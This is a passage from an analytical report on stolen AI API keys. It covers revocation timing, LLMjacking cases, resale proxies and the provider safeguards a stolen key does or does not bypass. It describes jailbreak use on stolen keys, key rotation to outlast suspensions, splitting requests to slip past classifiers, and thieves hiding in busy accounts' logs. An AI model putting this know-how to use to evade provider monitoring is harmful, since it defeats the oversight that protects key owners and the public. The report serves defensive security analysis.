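Under the exponential assumption, a key that a thief gets before it is revoked lasts another *T* minutes on average, which gives a rough idea of how much the thief can use it. If revocation takes a minute on average, most thieves who get the key in time can test it and send a few prompts. If it takes a day, they have about a day of access, which is enough for heavy use if the account's limits allow it.

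### Where the formula misleads

The figures for fast revocation depend heavily on the exponential assumption, which makes very early uses fairly common. In Entro's test, nobody tried a key in the first nine minutes. If no thief ever acted sooner than that and the average stayed at 17 minutes, the chance of a thief using the key before a one-minute revocation would fall from 6% to about 0.001%. With a one-day revocation, it would stay at 99%. The formula is therefore a good guide only to slow revocation, because the result for fast revocation depends on a few very quick thieves.

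The number of thieves matters for the same reason. If ten times as many people searched GitHub independently, the first use would come in about a tenth of the time, or 1.7 minutes. A one-minute revocation would then come too late 37% of the time instead of 6%. Cheap AI agents that search for keys could plausibly cause an increase of that size.

The average time to revocation can also be misleading when a few keys go uncaught. Suppose GitHub recognizes 95 of every 100 leaked OpenAI keys and OpenAI disables those after a minute on average, while the other five work for about 30 days. Thieves would get to use five of the 95 and nearly all of the other five, or about ten keys in total. But the average time to revocation across all 100 keys is a day and a half, and with that average the formula gives 99 stolen keys instead of ten.

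The 95 is only an illustration, but it shows where a provider should direct its effort. Instant revocation would protect the five keys that GitHub recognizes but thieves reach first. It would not protect the other five, which need better detection or automatic expiry.

A first use may also do little harm. In most of the decoy experiments, thieves first tested the key or tried to run a cheap model. If the provider disables the key a minute later, the thief gains little beyond knowing that it worked. The formula counts this as a loss, so it overstates the damage when revocation is fast.

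### Leaks that nobody reports

GitHub reports keys to their issuers only when it finds them in public repositories. If a company pays GitHub to scan its private repositories, GitHub alerts the company, but not the issuer, to any keys it finds there.

Websites have no comparable system that covers all providers. Google looks for its own exposed keys, and volunteers such as Cutler report keys to the companies that issued them. Otherwise revocation depends on the owners, who revoked only about a quarter of their keys within two weeks of a researcher's warning. If keys on websites stay live for a year on average, a thief who takes three days to try one will find that it still works 99% of the time.

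A provider has even less evidence of a leak when a thief takes keys from a company's server or a developer's machine. Those keys may never appear where a scanner could find them, and the victim may not know about the theft. The provider can still notice a change in an account's traffic, as one did when thieves used Comet's keys. But the traffic changes only after the thief starts using the key, so by then the provider can limit the damage but can't prevent the misuse.

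Because of this difference between GitHub and the other sources, a thief should have a better chance of getting a working key to a restricted model from a company's gateway or an infected machine than from GitHub. GitHub's patterns match a key's form, which presumably doesn't depend on which models the key can access. If a vetted customer posts an OpenAI or Anthropic key on public GitHub, the provider should disable it as quickly as a student's.

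## What stolen keys have been used for

Thieves with working keys have mostly wanted free or cheap access to models that anyone with a payment card could buy. They have resold the access, used it to run sexual role-play chatbots, and supplied it to people in countries that providers exclude. By 2026 criminals could also buy a hacking tool built to run on stolen keys. The published cases are less reliable evidence about rare and dangerous uses, because many thefts are discovered only when someone runs up a large bill.

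### How LLMjacking got its name

The security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024 for an attack described in *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024). Intruders exploited a known flaw in a server running Laravel, a toolkit for building websites, and copied cloud credentials. They then tried to use those credentials to run Anthropic's Claude.

The intruders' software could check credentials for ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft's Azure cloud. During these checks it established what a credential could do, how heavily the intruders could use it and, where possible, whether the owner was recording prompts, but it sent no real prompts. Brucato found signs that the intruders planned to sell the access, but reported no sale.

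Brucato's estimate that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day has often stood in for the cost of LLMjacking. It is a worst-case calculation, and no victim had received such a bill. AWS's starting quota for Claude 2 was 500,000 tokens a minute in each region where it ran the model, and a thousand tokens cost $0.016 on average. A thief who used the whole quota in four regions for all 1,440 minutes of a day would spend:

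500 × $0.016 × 1,440 × 4 = $46,080

The average price is accurate only if the thief receives as many tokens as they send. Answer tokens cost three times as much as prompt tokens, but in a long chat the prompts are usually longer than the answers because the software resends the earlier conversation each time. Even a thief who used the full quota for chatbots would therefore probably have cost the victim less than an estimate based on the average price.

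In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day by assuming that a thief would run Claude 3 Opus, which cost two or three times as much as Claude 2.

By late 2026, some victims were incurring fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and in some cases a total of $1 million before the thieves lost access. These figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), as summarized in David's *LLMjacking* (2026). They are extreme cases, so they don't show what a typical theft costs.

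### Selling access without handing over the key

A thief can sell the use of a stolen key without revealing it. The usual method is a reverse proxy, a server that works much like an AI gateway but uses stolen keys. Customers need little technical skill, and the provider sees only the proxy's requests, made on the key owner's account. One leaked key can therefore give access to many people whom the provider has never checked.

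The most detailed public account of such a business comes from Microsoft. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over stolen keys to Azure OpenAI, its service for selling OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the software. Providers adapted it and supplied it to customers, often at several levels of service and price. Users made images with it. By February 2025 Microsoft had named four alleged organizers, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

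Microsoft has given two accounts of where the keys came from. In its public announcement, it said the group had collected exposed credentials from public sources. In its court filing, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), it alleges systematic theft from several customers but says it doesn't know exactly how the group obtained all the keys. It also says at least one defendant had been active on a website that trades in data from breaches. Some of the keys may therefore never have been public, and better scanning of GitHub might not have stopped the group.

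The number of customers is also uncertain. After Microsoft seized one of the group's websites, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One sender, who may have had a grudge, claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft published the claim without confirming it.

Resellers' prices suggest that unofficial access has become cheap. David reports that one service sells unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month, and that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. The low price alone doesn't prove this, since resellers can also use fraudulent accounts. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another reseller that offers the Chinese model GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, about 5% of the official price of $1.12. GLM's weights are public, so part of that discount could come from running the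 model on cheaper computers.

Criminals sell session tokens as well as API keys. A session token keeps a browser logged in, so a thief who has one can use the account without its password. Criminals get these tokens from malware that copies saved logins. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes one collection of stolen data that contained thousands of working session tokens but only dozens of working API keys. Session tokens give thieves another way in when a provider revokes keys quickly. However, many of the tokens in the collection were for general accounts with companies such as Google and Microsoft, so it doesn't show that stolen logins supply more model access than stolen keys.

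Buyers on criminal forums aren't necessarily experts. Sophos, a security company, found newcomers offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and forum members asking one another for help with basic setup. Resale gives such buyers keys they would have trouble collecting and testing themselves.

### Role-play and forbidden images

Sexual role-play is the best-documented use of stolen model access. The security company Permiso had been seeing LLMjacking at its clients since February 2024, almost always after someone exposed a key on GitHub. None of those clients was recording prompts, which AWS does only if the customer asks. So on June 25, 2024, Permiso switched on recording and posted one of its own AWS keys on GitHub as a decoy, which thieves used to run chatbots.

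Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that thieves on twelve networks tried to use the key over the next six weeks, starting within minutes. Heavy use began only on August 5, when a role-play service started sending thousands of prompts. The models answered more than 75,000 of them in two days. Almost all were sexual, and a small share involved the sexual abuse of children. AWS blocked the activity on August 6, about 35 hours after heavy use began and 42 days after the first misuse.

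Krebs on Security (2024) reported that a sex-chat service had picked up the key within minutes, and described the experiment as lasting two days. But Permiso's timeline shows a gap of about six weeks between the first attempts and the surge of prompts. The thieves may have stored the key until someone needed it, or sold it. A quiet month after a few failed or trivial requests on a leaked key doesn't mean the danger has passed.

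AWS had noticed the leak on the first day and emailed Permiso. AWS quarantined the key on August 1, but the quarantine didn't yet cover AI models, so the role-play service could start using the key four days later. AWS objected that the researchers had deliberately ignored its warnings. That is fair, since an attentive owner would have disabled the key in June. But Permiso's clients had also left keys exposed outside of any experiment.

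The experiment cost Permiso $3,500, mostly for the 75,000 prompts. That is about five cents a prompt, or $1,750 a day. Even a busy chat service ran up less than 4% of what a thief could in theory spend in a day, according to Brucato's worst case.

The service got the models to produce forbidden material with common jailbreaks that work from any account. The stolen key gave the service free computing time and meant that any ban would have fallen on the key's owner, but it didn't switch off any safeguards. Permiso suspected a particular role-play website because its characters had the same names as those in the prompts. The website denied involvement and said it ran its own models.

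Sysdig recorded similar activity the same summer. It logged more than 85,000 requests to Amazon Bedrock made with stolen credentials, 61,000 of them within three hours on July 11. About 95% of the prompts it analyzed were role-play, mostly adult. The rest included a request for help with a puzzle. Sysdig doesn't say how long each credential worked.

Two companies independently found the same pattern, so the evidence is fairly convincing for AWS in 2024, but the pattern may not hold for other thieves. Both companies could read prompts only when an account was recording them, and a popular reverse proxy program rejects such accounts by default. Sysdig also saw attackers turn the recording off. People with more to hide than sexual role-play would have had more reason to take these precautions.

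Microsoft alleges that the group Storm-2139 used stolen keys to access OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, and make thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024, when it found that customers' keys were being used to produce prohibited content, and then learned that the keys were stolen. It hasn't published how long each key worked.

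Microsoft's filing also describes seven users, three of whom don't appear to have made anything that broke the company's rules. Those three apparently wanted to use an image generator without an account of their own. Microsoft presumably chose to sue the worst offenders, so harmless use may have been more common among the group's customers than three in seven.

### Getting past location rules and application forms

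Some users of stolen keys could not have bought the same access openly. In 2024 Sysdig found a prompt in Russian that had been sent to Claude through someone else's AWS account. It was about a university project, a chatbot to show students their timetables and grades. Names in the text indicated that the writer was at a university in Russia, where Amazon had restricted its services after the invasion of Ukraine.

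Sysdig believes the student reached Claude through a bot hosted outside Russia that relayed the prompts. If so, the student may have been a reseller's customer who didn't know where the access came from. The location rule failed because Amazon could see the relay's address but not the student's. The harm was slight, since a timetable chatbot is an ordinary student project.

The case doesn't show how common such users are. Sysdig saw many other prompts in Russian, but only this one had enough detail to prove it came from inside Russia. In a set of about 4,800 prompts, 80% were in English and 10% in Korean, so Russian made up less than a tenth, though people in excluded countries can also write in English.

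Sysdig lists people banned by providers as another group of buyers but gives no example. There is clearly some demand from banned users, since the role-play website that Permiso suspected used the words "Banned from OpenAI?" in its advertising, according to Krebs on Security. If the website did run its own models, as it said, it met that demand without using stolen keys.

Thieves also got past light vetting. In 2024 AWS customers had to request each model before using it, and for some models they had to fill in a short form with the organization's name, its website and a reason. Permiso saw thieves complete the form themselves or reuse the owner's earlier answers. Thieves could therefore use models that the owner had never switched on, if the stolen credential's permissions allowed the request. Brucato called the requirement a speed bump. The providers' current programs for restricted models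 require much stronger evidence than a website address, so this failure is weak evidence about them.

### Large thefts with no known purpose

The public accounts of two large thefts in 2026 don't explain what the thieves wanted.

The first victim was a team of three developers in Mexico that usually spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services. Someone used its key to access the text and image versions of Gemini 3 Pro and ran up $82,314 in charges in about two days in February. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that Google had offered no reduction. A company representative said customers are responsible for securing their credentials.

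The main source for this story is a Reddit post by one of the developers. How the thief got the key is disputed. Some people claimed that the developers had uploaded it to a public site such as GitHub, but the developers denied knowingly exposing it. When the developers discovered the misuse, they deleted their exposed keys and switched off access to Gemini.

At that rate, the thief was spending about $1,700 an hour. In Leon's tests, standard Google keys kept working for a median of 16 minutes after deletion. If this was a standard key, the delay alone could have cost the team around $460, more than two months of its normal spending.

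The second victim was METR, a research organization that tests the abilities of AI models. In March 2026 a thief stole one of its keys and spent about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The models' developer had given METR the credits, so METR didn't lose that money.

METR (2026) traced the theft to a researcher who was running AI agents on a personal rented server. The researcher had used AI to write the application, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login check, which left the server open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker was looking through newly registered websites for AI projects. Once in, the attacker asked one of the agents for its key and set up a way to get back into the server.

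METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed for so long. Its staff were used to heavy token use and odd error messages, including false rate-limit warnings, because testing a model produces both. METR's internal dashboard didn't show every user how many requests had hit rate limits. Because the credits were free, there was no growing bill, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on the key. Eventually the staff realized that the extra use wasn't from any evaluation.

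These conditions probably exist at other organizations that matter for access restrictions. Outside testers and large AI companies are more likely than small firms to have very high limits, free or prepaid use, and traffic that varies widely from week to week, so the organizations whose keys are worth most to a thief may also be the slowest to notice a theft.

The stolen key gave access only to models that were already public. METR keeps tighter control over its keys to unreleased models and to models without the usual safeguards. In a separate campaign that May, attackers who may have wanted frontier models probed METR's systems, but METR believes they got no sensitive data.

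METR doesn't say what the March thief used the access for. The theft averaged about $29,000 a day, roughly 16 times the daily cost of the role-play service on Permiso's account, though the models and prices were different. One person typing questions could hardly have spent that much, so the thief was probably reselling the access or running a large automated job, such as the distillation OpenCode suspected after its own breach in October.

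### Attacks on other people's systems

Attackers can also use stolen keys to hack at the key owners' expense. The security company Bitsight studied thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026 and found a seller offering an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. According to Pogorelec, the buyer supplies the keys, sets a spending cap and gives the tool a list of targets. The cap could keep the charges small enough for an owner to miss.

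The seller claimed that the tool had found 1,072 suspected weaknesses on 199 machines, which is not a count of break-ins. Bitsight couldn't verify the claim, but argued that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate. Pogorelec doesn't name any organization attacked with the tool. Bitsight's work is good evidence that criminals see a market for stolen keys to use in attacks, but it reveals little about how much damage has followed.

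Pogorelec writes that the setup sidesteps the provider's safety training. A stolen key can't do that on its own, so if the tool does get around refusals, it must do so through how it words its requests. But an attacker with a supply of stolen keys can easily continue after a ban by switching to the next key.

Skilled criminals can avoid stealing keys by running open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek on rented servers, where no provider reads the prompts or bans anyone. Bitsight found that forum members were talking much more about these models. Some criminals also remove the models' safety training. An attacker who can do the job with an open-weight model has little need for a stolen key to a closed one, unless the closed model is better at the task or the attacker wants someone else to pay. The attackers whose agents Amazon recorded seem to have combined the two approaches, using cheap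 Chinese models to hunt for keys.

### How the thefts came to light

| Theft | How the thief got the key | How long it worked | How someone noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permiso's decoy, 2024 | From GitHub, where Permiso had posted it | 42 days | AWS detected the misuse |
| Storm-2139, 2024 | Not fully known | Not published | Microsoft found prohibited content |
| Gemini bill, February 2026 | Disputed | About two days | The developers discovered it, presumably from the charges |
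| METR, March 2026 | From an AI agent on an exposed server | Three weeks | Staff couldn't match the use to an evaluation |

In three of these cases the thief used a great deal of computing time, and in the fourth Microsoft found content that broke its rules. A careful thief could avoid both. At the five cents a prompt that Permiso paid, a hundred questions about how to attack a power company would cost $5, which few owners would notice on a bill. The provider's classifiers might still catch the questions, but splitting the work into innocent-looking parts would make that less likely.

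These cases come mostly from decoys, victims and a lawsuit, so they don't rule out the use of stolen keys for serious cyberattacks or work on biological weapons. The providers have much better evidence, because they can often read the prompts and may later learn that the account's owner didn't send them.

Even a provider can't always check what a stolen key was used for. Microsoft lets some Azure OpenAI customers with sensitive data switch off abuse monitoring, and it stores no prompts for those who do. If someone stole a key from one of these customers, Microsoft might be able to see how much the thief had used the model but not what the thief had asked.

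Providers' published research on misuse may also group cases in ways that hide whether a key was stolen. Anthropic studied people who misused its models for hacking and found that the most dangerous differed from the rest in the techniques they asked about. The risk of their actions did not depend on whether they used the API or a product such as Claude Code. An API user may have a stolen key or a valid one, so this comparison can't show whether stolen keys attract more dangerous users.

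### Who reports a theft, and why

Some victims have more reason than others to go public. The Mexican developers wanted help with a bill they couldn't pay, and publicity might have put pressure on Google. A company that has already paid, or has lost only a few hundred dollars, gains little by disclosing that it mishandled a key, so public accounts probably overrepresent large bills. A victim with access to restricted models has another reason to stay silent, because the provider might withdraw that access.

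METR reported the theft even though it lost no money, and it described its own mistakes in detail. But it depends on AI companies for access to their models. It showed the report to several of them before publication and made what it calls minor wording changes in response. It didn't name the company whose credits the thief spent.

Security companies have a commercial interest in large numbers, which helps explain why the $46,000 estimate is more popular than Permiso's actual bill of $3,500. The same incentive should make them keen to publish a case in which a stolen key was used in a major attack. But they can do so only if they see the prompts, and most of their clients don't record them.

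A provider that publishes a case of dangerous misuse can show that its monitoring works, but it also reveals that its first layers of defense failed. Microsoft publicized the Storm-2139 case partly to deter others, after it had identified suspects and seized a website. It left the prompts and images out of its court filings to keep them from spreading. That was reasonable, and a provider would have even stronger reason to withhold details of a request about biological weapons. Outsiders would then have trouble judging how much the stolen key had helped.

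## Which restrictions a stolen key removes

A stolen key gets a thief past the checks that a provider makes when a customer signs up, such as verifying identity and payment, but not past the safeguards that apply to every request. With an ordinary customer's key, a thief can use a model for free and under someone else's name, but the model still refuses the same requests. A privileged key can give access to a model that the public can't use. Few leaks of privileged keys are publicly known, but one key leaked at xAI still worked about two months after a security company had warned the employee who exposed it.

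### Checks the owner has already passed

OpenAI checks a government ID when someone joins its program for vetted security researchers, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Software that calls the API only has to send the key, and OpenAI treats the request as coming from a customer it has already checked.

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a setting that protects logins by turning off passwords, shortening sessions and alerting the user to each new login, but the setting does nothing about a stolen API key.

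OpenAI's ID checks for API customers also verify an organization, not each user, as the analyst Avivah Litan told IT Brew (2025) when OpenAI introduced them. A firm with 500 engineers looks to OpenAI like one customer, and a thief using the firm's key looks like any other unnamed user at the firm.

A stolen key also bypasses screening against sanctions lists. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI uses the identity company Persona to compare new signups with more than 100 sanctions and warning lists. A thief doesn't sign up, so this screening doesn't check the thief's name.

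OpenAI says that nobody can manually override the result of its organization check, though some applicants can retry or appeal. Someone OpenAI has rejected might therefore badly want a verified customer's key, while someone who could pass the check would gain little beyond free use. Verified status can also be wrong when no key has been stolen. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from some individual members of its security program, and told them to verify again.

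A stolen key lets the thief use the model at the owner's expense until the owner's money or spending limit runs out. The thief also gets the owner's rate limits but shares them with the owner. If the thief uses the whole allowance, the owner's programs start to fail, which can reveal the theft. METR missed that sign in March 2026 because its staff were used to rate-limit errors.

A stolen key only partly satisfies location rules. The owner's card passes the provider's check on the account, but the provider can still look up the internet address each request comes from. A thief who sends requests directly from an excluded country may therefore get the owner's account blocked. Resellers avoid this by sending their customers' requests through a relay. The Russian student whose prompts reached Claude through a relay was probably using such a reseller. A relay would work just as well with an account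 opened under a false name, but a stolen key provides an account whose payment method and history the provider already accepts.

OpenAI has stricter location rules for its security program, which it doesn't offer in every region. The FIDO Alliance reports that OpenAI is tightening restrictions on high-risk organizations and jurisdictions. If OpenAI enforces these rules only when it admits a customer, a stolen key bypasses them.

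A ban applies to an account, so a banned person can get back in with someone else's key. If the thief's misuse then gets the owner's account banned, the ban can hurt the owner more than the thief. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes seven-day suspensions, which customers can appeal. OpenAI also warns that its systems sometimes flag legitimate security research, so an owner who doesn't know about the theft could easily mistake the suspension for a false alarm. If the owner wins the appeal without replacing the key, the thief regains access too.

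OpenAI's published terms for the security program also make an approved customer responsible for everything anyone does with its approved API keys, and the usual limits on its liability don't apply. The customer must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects unauthorized use, but fear of a large liability could tempt it to keep quiet.

### Safeguards that still apply

A thief with only a key can't retrain the model, so the model refuses the same requests from the thief as from the owner. The classifiers that screen requests and answers also still apply, because they run on the provider's servers.

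Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions. An ordinary Anthropic key can reach Fable 5.2 but not Mythos 5.2, which has some safeguards lifted. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. For most scientific work, a thief would therefore gain almost nothing from a key to Mythos. The gap is probably much wider for hacking, but Anthropic reports only Mythos's score on its cybersecurity tests.

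Stolen keys can still weaken safeguards indirectly, because they make failed attempts cheap. Suppose each attempt to get a forbidden answer succeeds with probability *p*, and the provider suspends an account after *n* attempts. A thief with *k* keys then gets at least one forbidden answer with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nk)

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (*p*) and each key allows 50 attempts before it is suspended (*n*). One key then gives the thief a 5% chance of success, and 20 keys give a 63% chance. The values of *p* and *n* are invented, and the formula probably overstates the thief's chances. It treats the attempts as independent, but a model that refuses one version of a trick will usually refuse similar ones. The thief could also get extra attempts by opening accounts under false names. Still, if a provider relies on suspensions to stop repeated attempts, a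 supply of stolen keys weakens its safeguards.

Some customers' accounts have weaker safeguards from the start. Many people who defend computer systems had found that frontier models refused too much of their work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6 Cyber, which refuses less. A thief who stole one of these defenders' keys could also get fewer refusals.

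Even a key stolen from a customer with expanded access removes only some of the safeguards. Anthropic says that its Cyber Verification Program adjusts only the cybersecurity safeguards, while those for biology apply in every tier. A thief who got into a security team's account might get help writing an attack on a computer network, but the model should still refuse to help with a biological weapon. OpenAI also keeps some cybersecurity safeguards for customers in its most permissive tier.

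### Logs that name the wrong customer

After a key is stolen, the provider still records the requests made with it, but attributes them to the key's owner. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Mythos models for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the stated purpose is to catch new kinds of attack, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over several requests. The last of these is particularly hard to spot on a stolen key, because the thief's requests are mixed with the owner's.

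A thief's flagged requests are harder to notice on a busy account. If a company sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day and a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them, the account gets 50 flags a day. If a thief then sends 100 requests with the same key and the classifier flags 20 of them, that day's total rises to 70, which the provider might attribute to a busy day. The same 20 flags would be obvious on a hobbyist's account that normally sends 20 requests a day and has almost none flagged.

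Security firms' accounts have the fewest cybersecurity safeguards, and they are also the accounts where a thief's attacks are hardest to recognize. The staff ask about attacks all day, so the thief's questions may look like theirs.

The customer's software adds the labels that let OpenAI suspend one user instead of the whole company. A thief who calls the API directly doesn't use that software, so any label on the thief's requests can't be used to identify the thief.

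Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts. Those who already had one when they joined Anthropic's security program can keep it for Mythos 5.2. If a thief used a key from such an account, Anthropic might have no stored prompts to review after it learned of the theft. OpenAI partly compensates for missing records by blocking individual suspicious requests to its cybersecurity models from customers without stored prompts, in addition to suspending accounts.

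Anthropic is preparing to automatically monitor prompts stored on the customer's own systems instead. This would preserve a record that Anthropic now lacks for these customers. But an intruder who stole a key by breaking into those systems might also be able to read or alter the record.

### A hobbyist's key, a company's key and an evaluator's key

METR has to decide how carefully to protect each key it holds, so it sorts its data into four classes, from least to most sensitive:

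1. Published data, such as test results on its website.
2. Generic model access, which includes API keys to public models.
3. Sensitive model access, which includes keys to non-public models, to models without their production safeguards, and to a model's hidden chain of thought. This is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer and that the provider doesn't show to ordinary customers.
4. Highly sensitive information, such as how a company trains its models or when it will release them.

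METR keeps the two most sensitive classes behind internal barriers, which helps explain why the March 2026 theft exposed only a generic key.

METR designed its classes to protect all its data, so they aren't a perfect ranking of how much a stolen key would weaken access restrictions. For example, a key to a public model with zero data retention stays in the generic class, even though a thief using it would leave less evidence. METR calls its scheme simplified and says finer distinctions are becoming more important, such as whether a model is open only to customers who have passed an identity check. The classes don't make that distinction, which would matter for many large companies' keys.

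The table compares three typical keys. It assumes that the owners have set up no extra protection.

| Restriction | Hobbyist's key | Large company's key | Key of an evaluator or vetted security team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Owner pays, and soon notices a large bill | Owner pays, and may overlook a small increase | Owner may have free credits and no bill |
| Identity checks | Perhaps only a payment card | Organization has often passed an ID or business check | Organization has usually shown why it needs the access |
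| Location rules | Account is accepted, but the thief's address can give them away | Same, though traffic from several countries may be normal | Same, unless the provider accepts only registered addresses |
| Rate limits | Low | High | Often very high |
| Bans | Hobbyist loses the account | Company's products may stop working | Testing or security work may stop |
| Logs | Thief's requests stand out | Thief's requests are easy to miss | Thief's requests may look like the owner's work |
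| Safeguards | All apply | Nearly always all apply | Some may be lifted |
| Models | Public | Public, including some that require an ID check | May include unreleased or restricted models |
| METR's class | Generic | Generic, in most cases | Sensitive, if the key opens restricted access |

A thief can send more requests with a company's key than with a hobbyist's, and can hide them better, but either key usually reaches only models that the public can buy. A stolen key is likely to open a capability that is closed to nearly everyone only if its owner had special access.

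For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A thief who got past METR's internal barriers might therefore find keys to unreleased models from more than one company, although the developers may have given METR some of that access without keys.

### Two leaked keys to xAI's models

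The best evidence that privileged keys leak comes from xAI. Two of its API keys appeared publicly on GitHub within a few months of each other in 2025.

A member of xAI's technical staff exposed the first key. GitGuardian told KrebsOnSecurity that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. (Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to a particular job.) The models included an apparently unreleased version of Grok, a development version, and a model with SpaceX in its name.

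GitGuardian automatically warned the employee on March 2. The key still worked on April 30, 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to submit the problem through xAI's bug bounty program, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws. A few hours later, the repository disappeared from GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity doesn't report when xAI revoked the key.

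The delay was partly due to one employee, who didn't act on a warning that xAI's security team may never have seen. But xAI had also issued a key that gave access to dozens of internal models and stayed valid for at least two months, and its own monitoring evidently hadn't led it to disable the key.

For those two months, anyone who found the key could have used models that xAI had closed to outsiders. The restriction failed completely, but that may not have been very dangerous. Dates in the models' names suggest that several came from late 2024, so they may have been no more capable than models xAI was already selling. They might have lacked some safeguards, but KrebsOnSecurity doesn't mention any test of that.

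The published evidence shows that the key let people query the models, but not that it let them change the models. It therefore doesn't support the warning from Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, that an attacker could alter the models or plant malicious code. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys, who first publicized the leak, saw no sign that the key exposed user or government data, but thought the models might reveal details of xAI's internal work. KrebsOnSecurity reports no misuse.

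The second key leaked in July through Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency. Krebs on Security reported that the key let anyone use more than four dozen xAI models. Apostol (2025), in *Marko Elez DOGE API Key Leak Exposes Access to 52 LLMs*, gives the exact number as 52 and says that Elez uploaded the file containing the key on July 13.

Caturegli warned Elez, who took the key off GitHub. But nobody revoked it, according to a news article reposted as aggregoctt's *DOGE staffer with access to Americans’ personal data leaked private xAI API*. Krebs published his story on July 14, one day after the upload. It isn't clear how long the key kept working after the warning.

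The July leak is much weaker evidence about restricted models than the first leak, in which GitGuardian identified models that appeared to be unreleased or internal. The 52 models in the July leak included Grok, which the public could already use, so the total doesn't show how many were closed to ordinary customers.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos

In April 2026 a small group of outsiders got access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations. This is the most serious known failure of a restriction on a frontier model's hacking abilities, but a leaked API key isn't named as the cause in the public accounts.

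Anthropic announced the program for Mythos Preview on April 7, and Bloomberg reported on April 21 that a group had accessed the model without authorization. Fortune (2026), summarizing Bloomberg's story, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was located online, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a startup that helps AI companies train models.

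The accounts differ on whether anyone stole a credential. *A Contractor's Keys Unlocked Anthropic's Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, from the AI security vendor PointGuard AI, says that the group used compromised credentials from a contractor. According to Fortune, the group needed only a member who already had a contractor's access. PointGuard's text describes the "keys" in its headline as contractor credentials, so the headline isn't evidence of a leaked API key. Fortune's version is probably more reliable because it comes directly from Bloomberg's reporting.

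The group seems to have exploited a second weakness. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, quotes someone who said the users had reportedly got in just by changing a model name. If so, the contractor's environment had permission to run Mythos, and the only remaining obstacle was that outsiders didn't know the model's name. If the server had checked whether that environment was entitled to the restricted model, it should have rejected the request.

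Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. A spokesperson said the breach hadn't affected Anthropic's own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*. That is reassuring about the model's weights, but the outsiders could get around the access restriction without breaking into Anthropic's systems if the contractor's systems could already reach the model.

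The group had used Mythos continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later, so logging hadn't stopped them. They reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, which limited the harm and may also explain why monitoring for attacks didn't expose them.

The Mythos case shows how unauthorized users can gain privileged access through a vendor soon after a model's release. It shouldn't be counted as a case of a leaked API key giving access to a restricted model, and faster revocation of keys exposed on GitHub wouldn't have prevented it.

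### The campaign against METR in May 2026

METR faced a different threat in early May 2026, when hackers seem to have singled it out. It learned of this from a tip. METR said the hackers appeared to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models, but it didn't explain how it inferred either motive.

The attackers used AI agents heavily to look for weaknesses. They tried passwords stolen from other services, requested login tokens, scanned newly launched services and tried to trick staff into revealing their credentials. METR found no evidence that the attackers obtained an API key or any other access to sensitive data.

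METR's public website for viewing test transcripts included a database search tool, and a bug let outsiders search unpublished results as well. METR had meant the database to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but it had included results from some sensitive models by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward.

The attackers had probed the same tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. After the tip, METR had taken the tool offline along with nearly all its other public services. It put the tool back online a few days later without noticing the bug, but the attackers didn't return to it.

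The criminals could have reached sensitive model output. Transcripts can reveal an unreleased model's abilities or its hidden reasoning, but they don't let a thief send the model new requests. The campaign is therefore good evidence that criminals target organizations with privileged access, but it is not evidence that any such organization lost a privileged key.

### Which credentials the vetted programs accept

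OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run programs that give carefully vetted organizations more help with cybersecurity. They differ on whether a stolen API key would be enough to use a member's access. The table shows the rules, as of early December 2026, for software that calls the models directly through each company.

| Program | Who can join | What members get | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on some models | API key from an approved project |
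| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on more models | API key from an approved project |
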